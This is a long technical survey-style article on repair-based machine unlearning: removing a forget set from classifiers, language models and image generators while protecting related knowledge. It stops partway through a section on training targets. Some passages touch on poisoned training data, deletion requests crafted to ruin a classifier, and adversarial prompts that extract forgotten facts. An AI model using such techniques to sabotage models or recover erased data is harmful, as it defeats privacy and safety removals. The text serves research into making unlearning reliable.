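# Repair-based machine unlearning: forgetting a target while reinforcing related knowledge

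## What unlearning removes, what it damages and what repair adds

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer retains or uses a chosen part of its training data. Most early work was a response to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their data, so companies need a way to remove those data from models already trained on them. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists uses that researchers have added since, including deleting copyrighted books, removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and undoing the effect of mislabelled examples or data planted by an attacker. Removal tends to damage knowledge related to the target, so some methods combine it with repair, which is training that protects, restores or strengthens the knowledge the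 model should keep.

The obvious way to delete data from a model is to train a new one without them. This is slow but feasible for a small image classifier. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) needed 1,559 seconds to retrain theirs, compared with 159 seconds for a method that only continues training on the remaining data and 1.8 seconds for one that trains the model directly to forget the unwanted examples. Retraining for 26 minutes is manageable once, but less so if deletion requests arrive every day. For large language models, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, regard full retraining as generally infeasible because of the scale of the training data and because outside auditors cannot access proprietary datasets.

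### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

An unlearning problem splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples, class, facts or concept that the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds everything it should keep. It is useful to divide the retain set further into adjacent examples, which closely resemble the forget set, and remote ones. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) does this with CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Aquarium fish form the forget set, the other four kinds of fish are adjacent, and the remaining 95 classes are remote.

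The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Nothing in the forget set ever touched its weights, so it serves as the standard for correct unlearning. In the formal version that Triantafillou and colleagues review, an unlearning procedure succeeds if, for every set $W$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in W] + \delta$$

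and the same holds with the two models swapped. The probabilities are there because training is random: two runs with different starting weights give different models, so the comparison is between distributions. With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, nobody could reliably tell from the weights which procedure produced them.

The retrained reference is also the baseline for measuring damage. Deleting data lowers accuracy somewhat even when the deletion is perfect, so collateral forgetting means only the loss on retained examples beyond what the retrained reference would show. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, removed a random eighth of the training photographs from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. With their best method, accuracy on unseen pictures of cats fell from 78.3% to 68.9%. This drop does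 not count as damage, because the retrained reference scored 67.4%.

### Gradient ascent, fine-tuning and the objective that joins them

Training adjusts a model's weights, $\theta$, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its examples. For classifiers and language models, the loss on one example is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The average losses on the forget set and the retain set are $\ell_f(\theta)$ and $\ell_r(\theta)$.

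Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set. The gradient $\nabla \ell_f$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ along it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla \ell_f(\theta)$$

Fine-tuning removal leaves the forget set alone. It continues ordinary training on the retain set only, in the hope that the forget set fades through neglect:

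$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \ell_r(\theta)$$

Most unlearning objectives for language models combine the two pressures, as Ji, Liu and colleagues observed in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024):

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{forget}}$ is any quantity that falls as the model forgets (for gradient ascent it is $-\ell_f$), $L_{\text{retain}}$ is usually $\ell_r$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on retention. At each step, the first term worsens predictions on the forget set, while the second repairs the damage this does to predictions on retained examples. Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves pure gradient ascent, and a very large $\lambda$ comes close to removal by fine-tuning on the retained data.

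In the ascent term, $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so training can always increase the loss by damaging the model further. The retain term protects only what its sample covers. Ji and colleagues showed both problems in one run. They trained a language model to forget a document about Isaac Newton while a retain term preserved its answers on a small set of other documents. After five passes over the data, the model no longer gave Newton's birthplace. It still gave Aristotle's, which the retain documents covered, but had lost Geoffrey Hinton's date of birth, which they did not cover. After ten passes, it answered all three questions by repeating the word "Christmas" (Newton was born on Christmas Day). A common precaution is to take smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set, as in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026).

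Fine-tuning removal is gentler but often removes little. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used it in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* to try to make a CIFAR-10 classifier forget one class. Accuracy on that class fell from 94% to 48%, whereas retraining gives zero. This is probably because a fully trained model already fits its retain set, so $\nabla \ell_r$ is close to zero and the weights hardly move. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) analyzes a simplified linear model whose learned weights split into a part that fits the retain data and a part that fits the forget data, and shows that fine-tuning leaves the second part unchanged.

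Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, put ascent and retraining on a single scale. Let $R$ be the loss that the retain examples contribute, plus the usual penalty on large weights, and $F$ the loss that the forget examples contribute. Original training minimises $R + F$, retraining minimises $R$, and ascent with a retain term minimises $R - \rho F$ for some positive $\rho$. Retraining is the case $\rho = 0$. Any active ascent that runs to its minimum therefore aims beyond the retrained reference, at a model that does worse on the forget set than one that never saw it. (Fine-tuning removal minimises $R$ as well, but a large network has many weight settings that do so, and fine-tuning settles on one close to where it started.)

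### Two goals that papers mix

Overshooting the reference is a fault if the goal is to match the retrained model, but not if the goal is to drive performance on the forget set as low as possible. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have confused aims like these and so judged methods by the wrong measures. They propose "untraining" for reversing the effect of particular examples, and would keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample.

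If the goal is to match a model retrained without the deleted data, high accuracy on the forget set can be correct. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues deleted an eighth of their photographs, and the retrained model still classified 86.3% of the deleted ones correctly because it had learned from thousands of similar photographs. Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, and their retrained model recognised 47.4% of the deleted couches. When Gao and colleagues deleted a whole class, their retrained model's accuracy on that class was zero. The correct score therefore depends on what a model can learn from the remaining data. A score below it is also an error, and Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues point out that over-forgetting is itself detectable.

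Matching that reference is of little use when the forget set is only a sample of what should be forgotten. If engineers have found only some of the poisoned examples in a training set, a model retrained without those examples would still learn the poison from the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods that work when all the corrupted data are known fail badly in this situation. They propose using as the standard a model that never trained on any instance of the concept. Experimenters can seldom build one, especially for a large language model, so they tend to aim for the lowest possible score on the forget set instead. That target is reasonable if a model without the concept would know none of the answers, but too strict if it could work out some of them from other knowledge.

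How to judge a repair depends on the goal of unlearning. Suppose a repair step raises accuracy on the deleted couches from 20% to 47%. This would count as correcting an overshoot if the goal is to match the retrained reference, but as restoring what unlearning removed if the goal is to suppress the concept.

### Why related knowledge falls with the target

A neural network uses some of the same weights to recognise horses and donkeys, such as those that respond to hooves, long muzzles and four-legged outlines. An unlearning step that makes the network worse at recognising horses weakens these shared weights, so it also gets worse at recognising donkeys. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports a similar effect in image generators, where methods that thoroughly suppress "horse" also produce visibly worse donkeys and zebras.

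The mechanism can be derived exactly for linear regression, where the model predicts $x^\top\theta$ for an example with features $x$. One step of gradient ascent on a forget example $x_f$ adds a multiple of $x_f$ to the weights, so the prediction for any other example $x_q$ shifts in proportion to $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$, the overlap between their features. Dolgova and Stich prove that the expected extra squared error on a retained example, compared with retraining, is proportional to the square of that overlap, up to terms that vanish as the dataset grows. If the overlap is zero, only those vanishing terms remain.

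Adding a retain term changes which overlap matters. In the linear case with a single forget example and $n$ training examples, the formula of Zhao and colleagues for the gap between the unlearned and the retrained model's prediction on an example $x_a$ reduces to

$$\frac{\rho}{n}\cdot\frac{k_{af}\,e_f}{1-\frac{\rho}{n}k_{ff}}, \qquad k_{af} = x_a^\top H_r^{-1} x_f$$

where $e_f$ is the retrained model's error on the forget example and $k_{ff}$ is the same overlap of that example with itself. The matrix $H_r$ records how firmly the retained data pin down each direction in the weights, and dividing by it discounts the features that many retained examples support. Pure ascent gets no such discount, and the raw overlap governs its damage. The denominator carries a warning as well. As $\rho k_{ff}/n$ approaches one, the gap grows without bound, which happens soonest for an unusual forget example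 that little in the retain set resembles.

The same pattern appears in real networks, which are not linear. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how far each retained example lies from the forget set in a language model's internal representation, and found that closer examples lost more of their original answers. This is a correlation, and the closer examples might be fragile for some other reason. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt came closer to a causal test in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026). They trained six language models on the same Wikipedia text and, for a varying share of the training steps, confined what the models learned from biology articles to a small group of weights. As a result, biology shared less structure with other topics, or was less entangled with them, in some models than in others. They then removed biology from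 all six models with three different methods. At an equal rise in loss on biology, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to retained topics in the least entangled models as in the most entangled one. With the third method, the damage differed by a factor of only 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped. Topics adjacent to biology (medicine, chemistry and earth science) were damaged more than remote ones. The researchers acknowledge that the special training may have changed other properties of the models, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout.

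Closeness to the deleted data does not always predict the final damage, though. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues tested a removal method that resets 30% of the weights and then fine-tunes them on the retain set. The retained photographs most similar to the deleted ones ended 0.31 points below the retrained reference, while the retain set as a whole ended 0.49 points below it. They attribute this to the similar photographs sitting in crowded regions, where many similar examples help the model relearn them, whereas rare examples depend on details that the model had memorised. Removal seems to damage adjacent knowledge first, but that knowledge may also be among the easiest to restore.

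### How an average hides the damage

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 retained test items. Removal halves its accuracy on the 50 items closest to the forget set, from 80% to 40%, and leaves the other 950 at 80%. The model now gets $950 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.4 = 780$ items right, so its average falls by only two points, to 78%. In general, the average falls by the share of items affected times the size of their fall, here $0.05 \times 40$, so the same fall in accuracy lowers the average less when it affects fewer items.

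In the couch experiment, accuracy after gradient ascent was 1.3 points below the retrained reference on the whole retain set, but 33.1 points below on the couches that the model should have kept. Those couches make up about 0.5% of the retained photographs, so their lower accuracy accounts for less than 0.2 of the 1.3 points. Gradient ascent barely distinguished the two groups of couches. The model still recognised 68.6% of those it should have forgotten and 66.6% of those it should have kept. Influence unlearning, which estimates the effect of the deleted examples on the weights and subtracts it, was only 0.3 points below the reference on the whole retain set but 25 points below on the retained couches.

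General benchmarks can also miss damage to related knowledge in language models. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark in which some knowledge appears in both the forget and the retain documents, found that almost all unlearning methods badly damaged this shared knowledge while preserving broad capabilities. Showing that a repair works therefore requires separate scores for adjacent and remote examples.

### Three meanings of repair

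Researchers use "repair" and its synonyms for three different results, which need different evidence. Suppose a model scores 80% on knowledge adjacent to the forget set, and removal alone would lower that to 60%. A method that protects this knowledge keeps the score higher, perhaps at 70%, and should be compared with the same removal without protection. A method that restores it lets the score fall and then raises it back towards 80%, so demonstrating restoration requires a measurement between the two steps. A method that strengthens it leaves the score above 80%, higher than before unlearning. Repair can run during forgetting, as in ROKA, which reinforces the target's neighbours, or afterwards, in an erase-then-repair sequence.

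The retain term in the general objective already protects retained knowledge to some degree, so a new method has to improve on that, not just on gradient ascent alone, which is easy to beat. Repair often restores only part of what was lost. UNSIR first damages the weights with noise, then runs a repair step on retained data. When it was used to remove three classes from Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 94.0% to 92.9%.

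Claims of strengthening need the most care, because accuracy on retained material can rise without any reinforcement of related knowledge. In the same test, the retrained reference scored 95.4% on the retained classes, well above the original model, presumably because it had three fewer classes to confuse them with. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set reached 95.2%. A repair method that gained one point over the original model here would have improved less than retraining did. An improvement on the adjacent examples can be credited to the repair itself only if the repaired model scores higher on them than both the retrained reference and a model that received the same amount of extra training on them without forgetting anything.

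## Choosing the related knowledge to reinforce

A repair protects only what its training examples cover, and no one can include everything a large model knows, so the examples have to be selected. The most useful examples cover the knowledge that removal would otherwise damage most.

### Predicting the damage before removal

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, tested whether they could predict from the text alone which knowledge unlearning would damage. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic, and unlearned each of the 100 sets separately. After each run, they measured the damage to the forget set, to other passages on the same topic, and to passages on the other nine topics. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting each successive word of a text.

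Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, raised perplexity by a factor of 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on the rest of the topic and 2.4 on the other topics. The order was the same for a second model and for two gentler unlearning methods, although the gentler methods raised perplexity on the forget set by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65.

Perplexity may exaggerate how much more unlearning harms adjacent knowledge than remote knowledge. Su and colleagues also tested the models unlearned by gradient ascent with multiple-choice questions about the same passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics, a gap of only 0.7 points between adjacent and remote knowledge.

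Their audit predicts how much of the damage will leak from a forget set $f$ to some other set of passages $e$. If $r_f$ and $r_e$ are the factors by which unlearning multiplies the perplexity of the two sets, the leakage is

$$\rho = \frac{\log r_e}{\log r_f}$$

A value of zero means that unlearning did not harm the other passages, and a value of one means that it harmed them as much as the target. The averages above give about 0.81 for passages on the same topic and 0.54 for the rest.

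The audit predicts this ratio from 80 numbers computed on the two sets of passages, such as their length, the variety of their vocabulary and how tightly each set clusters. It needs no gradients or unlearned model. The most informative was the distance between the centres of the two sets, measured with a small separate model that turns sentences into vectors. This fits the theory that damage depends on overlap in features, although the distance comes from a different network than the one being unlearned.

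On a topic new to the audit, the best of three prediction models explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in leakage, depending on the language model and the unlearning method. Those figures are somewhat high, because a user would have to choose the prediction model beforehand. For gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction model that did best in cross-validation explained 87% of the variation in cross-validation but only 50% on the new topic. Su and colleagues also report rank correlations of up to 0.93 in one place but 0.54 to 0.59 for the full audit on Llama in another, so it is unclear how well the audit ranks the risks.

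The audit takes little compute to run, but training it required 90 complete unlearning runs for each combination of model and method. It would be worthwhile mainly for a provider that expects many deletion requests. Su and colleagues suggest using its predictions to decide where to add retained data, but their experiments test only the predictions.

### Sampling the nearest examples more often

*What Should LLMs Forget* does use predicted damage, but it bases the prediction only on distance from the forget set. Its finding that closer examples are damaged more relies on ROUGE-L, which here measures how much of the same word sequence appears in the model's answers before and after unlearning.

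KARU uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and training then makes rewarded words more likely and penalised words less likely. When the question is about the target, KARU rewards refusals and penalises words that express the forgotten fact. When it is about knowledge the model should keep, KARU penalises refusals and rewards words that express the fact. Methods of this kind normally draw the retained questions at random, but KARU draws those near the forget set more often.

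To measure nearness, it takes the model's internal representation $h_x$ of each retained example and compares it with the mean $\mu_f$ and covariance $\Sigma_f$ of the forget set's representations:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h_x-\mu_f)^\top \Sigma_f^{-1}(h_x-\mu_f)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. Dividing by the covariance discounts directions in which the forget examples already vary a lot among themselves, so a retained example counts as close if it would look ordinary among them. KARU then ranks the examples from nearest to farthest and gives each a sampling weight:

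$$w(x) = 1+\beta\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{rank}(x)}{\lceil \alpha N\rceil}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of retained examples, $\alpha$ the fraction that gets extra weight and $\beta$ the largest possible bonus. With $N=1{,}000$, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=4$ (values chosen here for illustration), the nearest example gets a weight of almost 5, the hundredth gets 3, and everything from the two-hundredth onwards gets 1. The nearest 200 examples then make up about 43% of the draws instead of 20%.

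One pass over the retained data is enough to compute the distances. They could become outdated as the model changes, but in a check on part of the data, 95% of them changed by less than 2.8% during training, and their order hardly changed.

The main test used RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It scores the model's answers by ROUGE-L, with lower scores better for the target and higher scores better for neighbouring knowledge. The researchers trained with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and added the neighbourhood sampling last, so its effect can be separated from that of the rest of the method:

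| Training | Target, all questions | Target, adversarial prompts | Neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| PPO, uniform sampling | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO, neighbourhood sampling | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, neighbourhood sampling | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

Forgetting is nearly equal within each pair, so the comparison is fair. Sampling the neighbours more often raised their score by about six points, roughly a quarter of the loss from unlearning. This is good evidence that choosing the right examples limits damage, but not that it strengthens the neighbours, which still ended more than 16 points below their original score.

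However, adversarial prompts, which try to trick the model into revealing what it has forgotten, succeeded more often after neighbourhood sampling with both algorithms. The overall forget score barely changed because results on ordinary questions improved. Perhaps reinforcing knowledge about a person's close associates preserves indirect ways to recall information about that person, but the experiment did not test this.

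The complete KARU method forgot considerably more than RULE, an earlier reinforcement-learning method that rewards whole answers (23.7 against 30.3 with PPO, and 22.6 against 32.5 with GRPO). It kept more neighbouring knowledge than RULE with PPO and slightly less with GRPO. In the GRPO runs, KARU's other components had lowered the neighbour score from RULE's 71.9 to 65.3, and adding the sampling recovered most of the loss. On two other models, KARU again forgot more, but its neighbour scores were 0.4 to 3.1 points below RULE's in all four comparisons.

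### Entities linked to the target

Someone must collect retained examples before a distance can rank them. When the target is a person, the obvious source is facts about the places, people and other things mentioned in the target's own facts. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, use the example of Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian born in Florence. A model that forgets Varchi should still retain the fact that Florence is a city in Italy, so facts about Florence are direct neighbours.

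*OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) used an early rule of this type to build a dataset for forgetting 20 of the most popular subjects on Wikipedia. Candidate neighbours were people whose Wikipedia pages linked to and mentioned the subject's page, and were linked to and mentioned by it in return. For each subject, the rule selected the ten candidates whose pages had the most views over the previous three years. Removing overlaps left 144 people, and a language model wrote about 91,000 questions and answers from their pages.

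Models that rehearsed only general instructions forgot their targets about as well as models that also rehearsed the neighbours, but did much worse on retained knowledge. The training and test questions came from the same pool of 144 people, so the result shows that rehearsal protects the people it covers, but not whether it protects anyone else.

Bushipaka and colleagues object to requiring two-way links. Varchi's page links to Florence, but Florence's page does not link back, so the rule would exclude a neighbour that the removal directly affects. The page-view requirement also looks doubtful. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, rare examples were harder to recover than those with many similar ones around them. If language models behave the same way, choosing the most famous neighbours would favour those that least need reinforcement. GONE avoids both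 problems by taking its links from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as connections between entities.

### Entities of the same kind, and questions of the same form

Two entities can be neighbours without any link between them if they belong to the same category. Petrarch and Leonardo Bruni are neighbours of Varchi because all three were Italian humanists. Similarly, the other fish classes in CIFAR-100 are neighbours of the aquarium fish class.

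Bushipaka and colleagues compared linked neighbours with neighbours of the same kind. They used 20 little-known people because, they reasoned, real deletion requests seldom come from celebrities. They first trained a Llama model on all the relevant facts. One repair set contained 364 questions about linked entities, and another contained 1,144 questions about people in the same profession. Both also included 293 general-knowledge questions. The test covered all three types.

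The same-profession set preserved more knowledge under all three unlearning methods tested. With two of the methods, the linked set produced more forgetting, but some of that forgetting was probably general damage. Under gradient ascent with a retain term, the retained-knowledge score fell below 0.20 for ten of the 20 people, compared with an average of 0.73 before unlearning.

The larger set may have performed better because it was larger. A third set, with equal numbers of linked and same-profession questions, did not improve on the others overall, although it increased retained knowledge for individual people with the two methods based on preference training. Bushipaka and colleagues recommend mixing different kinds of neighbour, which is a sensible precaution, but their results only partly support it.

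Neighbours can also be related only by the form of the question, as with "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" and "When was Donald Trump born?" Bushipaka and colleagues credit this category to Chang and Lee (2025), whose *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* found that questions of the same syntactic form suffered most. A plausible reason is that training against the answer to one such question also weakens the general tendency to answer "When was X born?" with a date.

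If Chang and Lee are right, choosing neighbours by topic misses the most vulnerable examples. The experiments on distance do not settle this. Su and colleagues measured damage mainly on encyclopedia passages, which have no question form to share. KARU's internal distance might reflect a question's form as well as its subject, but the KARU experiments do not separate the two. Bushipaka and colleagues wrote their same-profession questions in a similar form to the forget questions, so they could not test the effect of form separately. An easy precaution is to include questions about unrelated people that use the same templates as the forget set.

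### Twin samples

*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) proposes replacing each deleted example with a similar one, to protect image classifiers from deletion requests intended to ruin them. The model's owner keeps a reserve of images that the model has never seen. If someone requests the deletion of a photograph of a deer, the owner unlearns it, finds the closest match in the reserve, and adds this "twin" to the repair data.

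They tested this by deleting 25 images of a single class from each of three classifiers, with each of two approximate unlearning methods. They then repaired each classifier by training it on the remaining data, either alone or together with twins. They selected the twins in several ways, by comparing raw pixels or the classifier's internal features. In the longer repairs, one of the sets with twins gave the highest accuracy in four of the six cases, and the remaining data alone was best in the other two.

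This support is weaker than it sounds because each case compared three or four sets with twins against only one without. If twins made no difference, we would still expect a set with twins to do best four or five times out of six.

A second experiment is more informative because it compares twins with random images from the reserve. Jasiorski and colleagues deleted 25 handwritten digits whose removal did far more harm to the model. Twins gave higher accuracy in three of four comparisons, for example 98.9% against 98.5%. In the fourth, random images gave 92.7% and twins 87.7%. Most of the recovery seems to come from further training on ordinary retained data, with twins adding a small and unreliable benefit.

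The repaired classifiers sometimes did better than the original. On a dataset of animal faces, the best repair reached 99.7%, compared with 99.3% before unlearning. That run used no twins, so the improvement cannot be due to the choice of neighbours. Extra training is a more likely cause.

A more basic problem is that twins bring back some properties of the examples they replace, as Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge. This may be acceptable if the goal is to delete one person's photograph and the owner has the right to use another. It defeats the purpose if the model is supposed to forget the concept that both photographs show.

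### Concepts that appear together in images

Image generators learn from pictures that contain many things at once. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing nudity can leave a generator unable to draw people, even when the prompt is "A person". Removing Van Gogh's style also suppresses stars, and removing the tench, a freshwater fish, suppresses freshwater scenes.

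Their method, ReCARE, finds such concepts from images of the target:

1. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well words match pictures, to list the words that fit these images best, and keeps those that come up most often.
2. It groups the words by meaning. For each word vector $e_t$ it calculates $\lVert e_t(I-e_ce_c^\top)\rVert$, which is the part of the vector that remains after removing its component along the target $e_c$.
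3. It discards the group with the smallest average remainder, which is too close to the target, and the group with the largest, which is probably irrelevant.
4. It goes through the surviving groups and removes individual words that still resemble the target.

When the target is nudity, the third step removes "naked" as too close to it and the name "Scarlett" as irrelevant. The fourth step removes "stripped" and "body". Words such as "person", "woman" and "figure" remain, and training then keeps the generator's behaviour on them similar to the original model's.

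Kim and colleagues also introduced the CARE score to measure success. They choose one concept for each target, such as "person" for nudity, and generate images from prompts that contain it. CLIP compares each image with that concept and with 80 unrelated object names. The score is the share of images that match the chosen concept best. It correlated strongly with human judgements of whether the concept was visible ($r=0.905$).

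In the human counts, people, stars and freshwater scenes survived much more often under ReCARE than under three earlier methods. This is the clearest evidence that automatic selection can find neighbours that general-purpose lists of objects miss. But the test used only one concept per target, and ReCARE had trained on at least one of the words tested, "person". As with the people in the *OPT-OUT* dataset, the result concerns neighbours used in the repair.

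ReCARE and KARU also treat the closest neighbours in opposite ways. KARU samples them most often because they are the most vulnerable, while ReCARE throws them out because they are likely to carry the target. Which is better depends on how cleanly the forget set has already been separated from the rest. RWKU supplies separate questions about the target and its neighbours, so KARU can afford to concentrate on the boundary. ReCARE starts from a raw list of words in which target and neighbours are still mixed. (ROKA looks for neighbours somewhere else again, in what different parts of the network contribute to its answers.)

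### General words and protected lists

Some of the knowledge at risk is in the forget set itself. In the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the title reveals the fact. The other words are ordinary English that the model needs elsewhere, yet plain gradient ascent makes all of them less likely. TIF, introduced by Zhou and colleagues in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2026), aims to preserve these general words.

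*What Should LLMs Forget* reports that words carrying the target knowledge made up only about 9% of the original model's answers to RWKU's forget questions. On questions about Stephen King, RULE shifted the model's predictions by an average of 0.77 at the knowledge words and 0.25 at the other, general words. If the 9% share also holds for these answers, there are about ten times as many general words, and they account for roughly three-quarters of the total change. Some of that change is harmless, since a model that refuses to answer needs different words. KARU neither rewards nor penalises general words, so it puts no direct pressure on them but does not actively protect them.

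A provider can also choose a repair set independently of the deletion request, by keeping a list of knowledge that no deletion should damage and rehearsing it every time. This helps protect the model when the person who submits the forget set is careless or hostile. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, point out that user-submitted forget sets are hard to audit and may cover other people's data. In their scheme, the user supplies only a name or short description, and the provider constructs both the forget set and the neighbours. Jasiorski and colleagues similarly suggest reserving twins for training data that are especially important or likely to attract deletion requests.

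### Do neighbours work better than general text?

Li and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of this. Their method, MAGE, first maps what the model associates with the target. It prompts the model about the target ten times and keeps the names that appear in at least two answers. It then prompts the model about the target in connection with each of those names, which adds another layer. The result is a memory graph in which names that come up together more often have stronger links.

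MAGE follows these links at random, favouring the strong ones, and has the model turn each connected pair of names into a question. For the forget set, the answer is always the target. With Taylor Swift as the target, one question is which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. For the neighbour set, MAGE starts from a closely associated name and rejects any path that passes through the target. In the same example, the answer to one neighbour question is Ed Sheeran.

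Li and colleagues tested whether these neighbours helped by keeping the forget set and replacing the neighbour set with ordinary Wikipedia text. They tested two versions of gradient ascent (GA) on eight famous people. GA+GD combines ascent with normal training on the retained examples, while GA+KL instead keeps the model's predictions on those examples close to its original predictions.

| Method | Retained data | Target score (lower is better) | Neighbour score (higher is better) |
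|---|---|---:|---:|
| GA+GD | Wikipedia text | 0.4834 | 0.5644 |
| GA+GD | Neighbours | 0.4861 | 0.5835 |
| GA+KL | Wikipedia text | 0.5353 | 0.6030 |
| GA+KL | Neighbours | 0.5407 | 0.6157 |

The gains are 1.9 and 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. Before unlearning, the neighbour score was 0.6895, so in both cases the better selection prevented only about 15% of the damage. The models also forgot slightly less when they rehearsed neighbours, which might account for part of the difference. The result covers only eight people and has no error ranges, so it is suggestive at best.

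In the same experiments, however, gradient ascent without any retained data reached a target score of 0.5366 and a neighbour score of 0.6382, so it forgot slightly more than GA+KL with neighbours and also preserved more. A better choice of neighbours therefore cannot be assumed to produce a better overall result. The comparison does not prove that the repair was useless, because the two runs used different learning rates and numbers of passes.

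### How the selection can fail

The most damaging mistake is to include the target in the repair set, because the repair then teaches the model what the removal is meant to erase. The *OPT-OUT* rule makes this mistake easy because it requires every neighbour's page to mention the target. The language model that wrote the questions also had instructions to cover as much of each page as possible, so without filtering, some questions about the neighbour will also be about the target. Sampling by distance can make the error worse. If a paraphrase of a forget example ends up in the retain set, it will rank among the nearest examples, so KARU would draw it especially often.

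Filtering by name catches only the obvious cases. Suppose the model has to forget that Bob is Anna's father. The repair set might contain the facts that Carl is Anna's brother and that Bob is the father of both Carl and his sister. Neither fact appears in the forget set, but together they give the answer. MAGE's ban on paths through the target might not help, because its neighbour questions could still describe the target without naming it. Bushipaka and colleagues suggest using knowledge graphs to draw the boundary, which would at least allow a search for chains of facts that lead back to the target.

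Whether such a chain is a mistake depends on the goal. A model retrained without the forget set could make the same inference from the retained facts, just as the retrained classifier recognised nearly half of the deleted couches. The facts can stay if the aim is to match that model, but preventing anyone from recovering the answer means also removing some true and otherwise harmless facts. ReCARE allows a similar loss when it leaves "body" unprotected.

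The repair set can also contain errors. In MAGE, the model writes its own questions and answers, some of which are false. Li and colleagues varied the share of correct statements in the forget set from 0% to 100% and found little effect on unlearning. Errors may matter more in the neighbour set, because training there reinforces each answer, and a false one could replace correct knowledge.

Finally, the sets may be out of proportion. If close neighbours take up too many of the training samples, remote knowledge gets less rehearsal. If a large retain set contains only a few relevant examples, the close neighbours get too little. The ratio of retained to forget examples also matters. Bushipaka and colleagues found that the common practice of matching them one to one produced hardly any forgetting. They instead trained on all 1,801 retained questions and repeated the 98 forget questions, so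 the model saw each forget question about 18 times per pass rather than once.

Much of the difference may therefore come from the amount of training. Extending one of the one-to-one runs to 100 passes produced a forgetting score of 0.79 and a retained-knowledge score of 0.78. The retained-knowledge score is above the original model's 0.73, but it cannot count as strengthening without a comparison model that received the same extra training and forgot nothing.

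Pairing each forget question only with neighbours of the same person improved results further. Compared with cycling through unrelated pairs, it increased forgetting by 12% under one method and left retained knowledge almost unchanged, though the benefit was small under another method. Bushipaka and colleagues suggest that related pairs give the model a more consistent signal, because gradients vary more when the paired questions are unrelated.

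## Choosing the training target for the repair

The repair set determines which examples the model rehearses, and the training target is the output or internal state that training pushes the model towards on those examples. Researchers mostly choose among the true label, the original model's output, the model's own current prediction and the original model's internal representation. These targets produce much the same repair when the original model is right and certain, but different repairs when it is wrong or unsure. Some methods also choose a target for the forget set, so that the model learns a sensible answer there instead of an arbitrary one.

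### Four targets for retained examples

The targets that concern outputs share one formula. Let $p_\theta(k\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to answer $k$ on a retained example $x$, and $t_k$ the target probability of that answer. The loss and its gradient are

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_k t_k \log p_\theta(k\mid x), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_\theta(k\mid x) - t_k$$

where $z_k$ is the model's raw score for answer $k$, before it turns scores into probabilities. Training raises the score of every answer that the model rates below the target and lowers the others, until the two agree.

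A true label gives probability 1 to the right answer $y$ and 0 to everything else, so the loss becomes the familiar cross-entropy:

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This target corrects the original model's mistakes as well as the damage from forgetting. It is the only one of the four that supplies information the original model lacked, so it has the best chance of raising accuracy above the original level. But it also trains the model on any mistakes in the labels, and pushes it towards complete certainty even where some doubt is reasonable.

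The second option takes $t_k$ from $p_0$, a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. Papers usually write this loss as a KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

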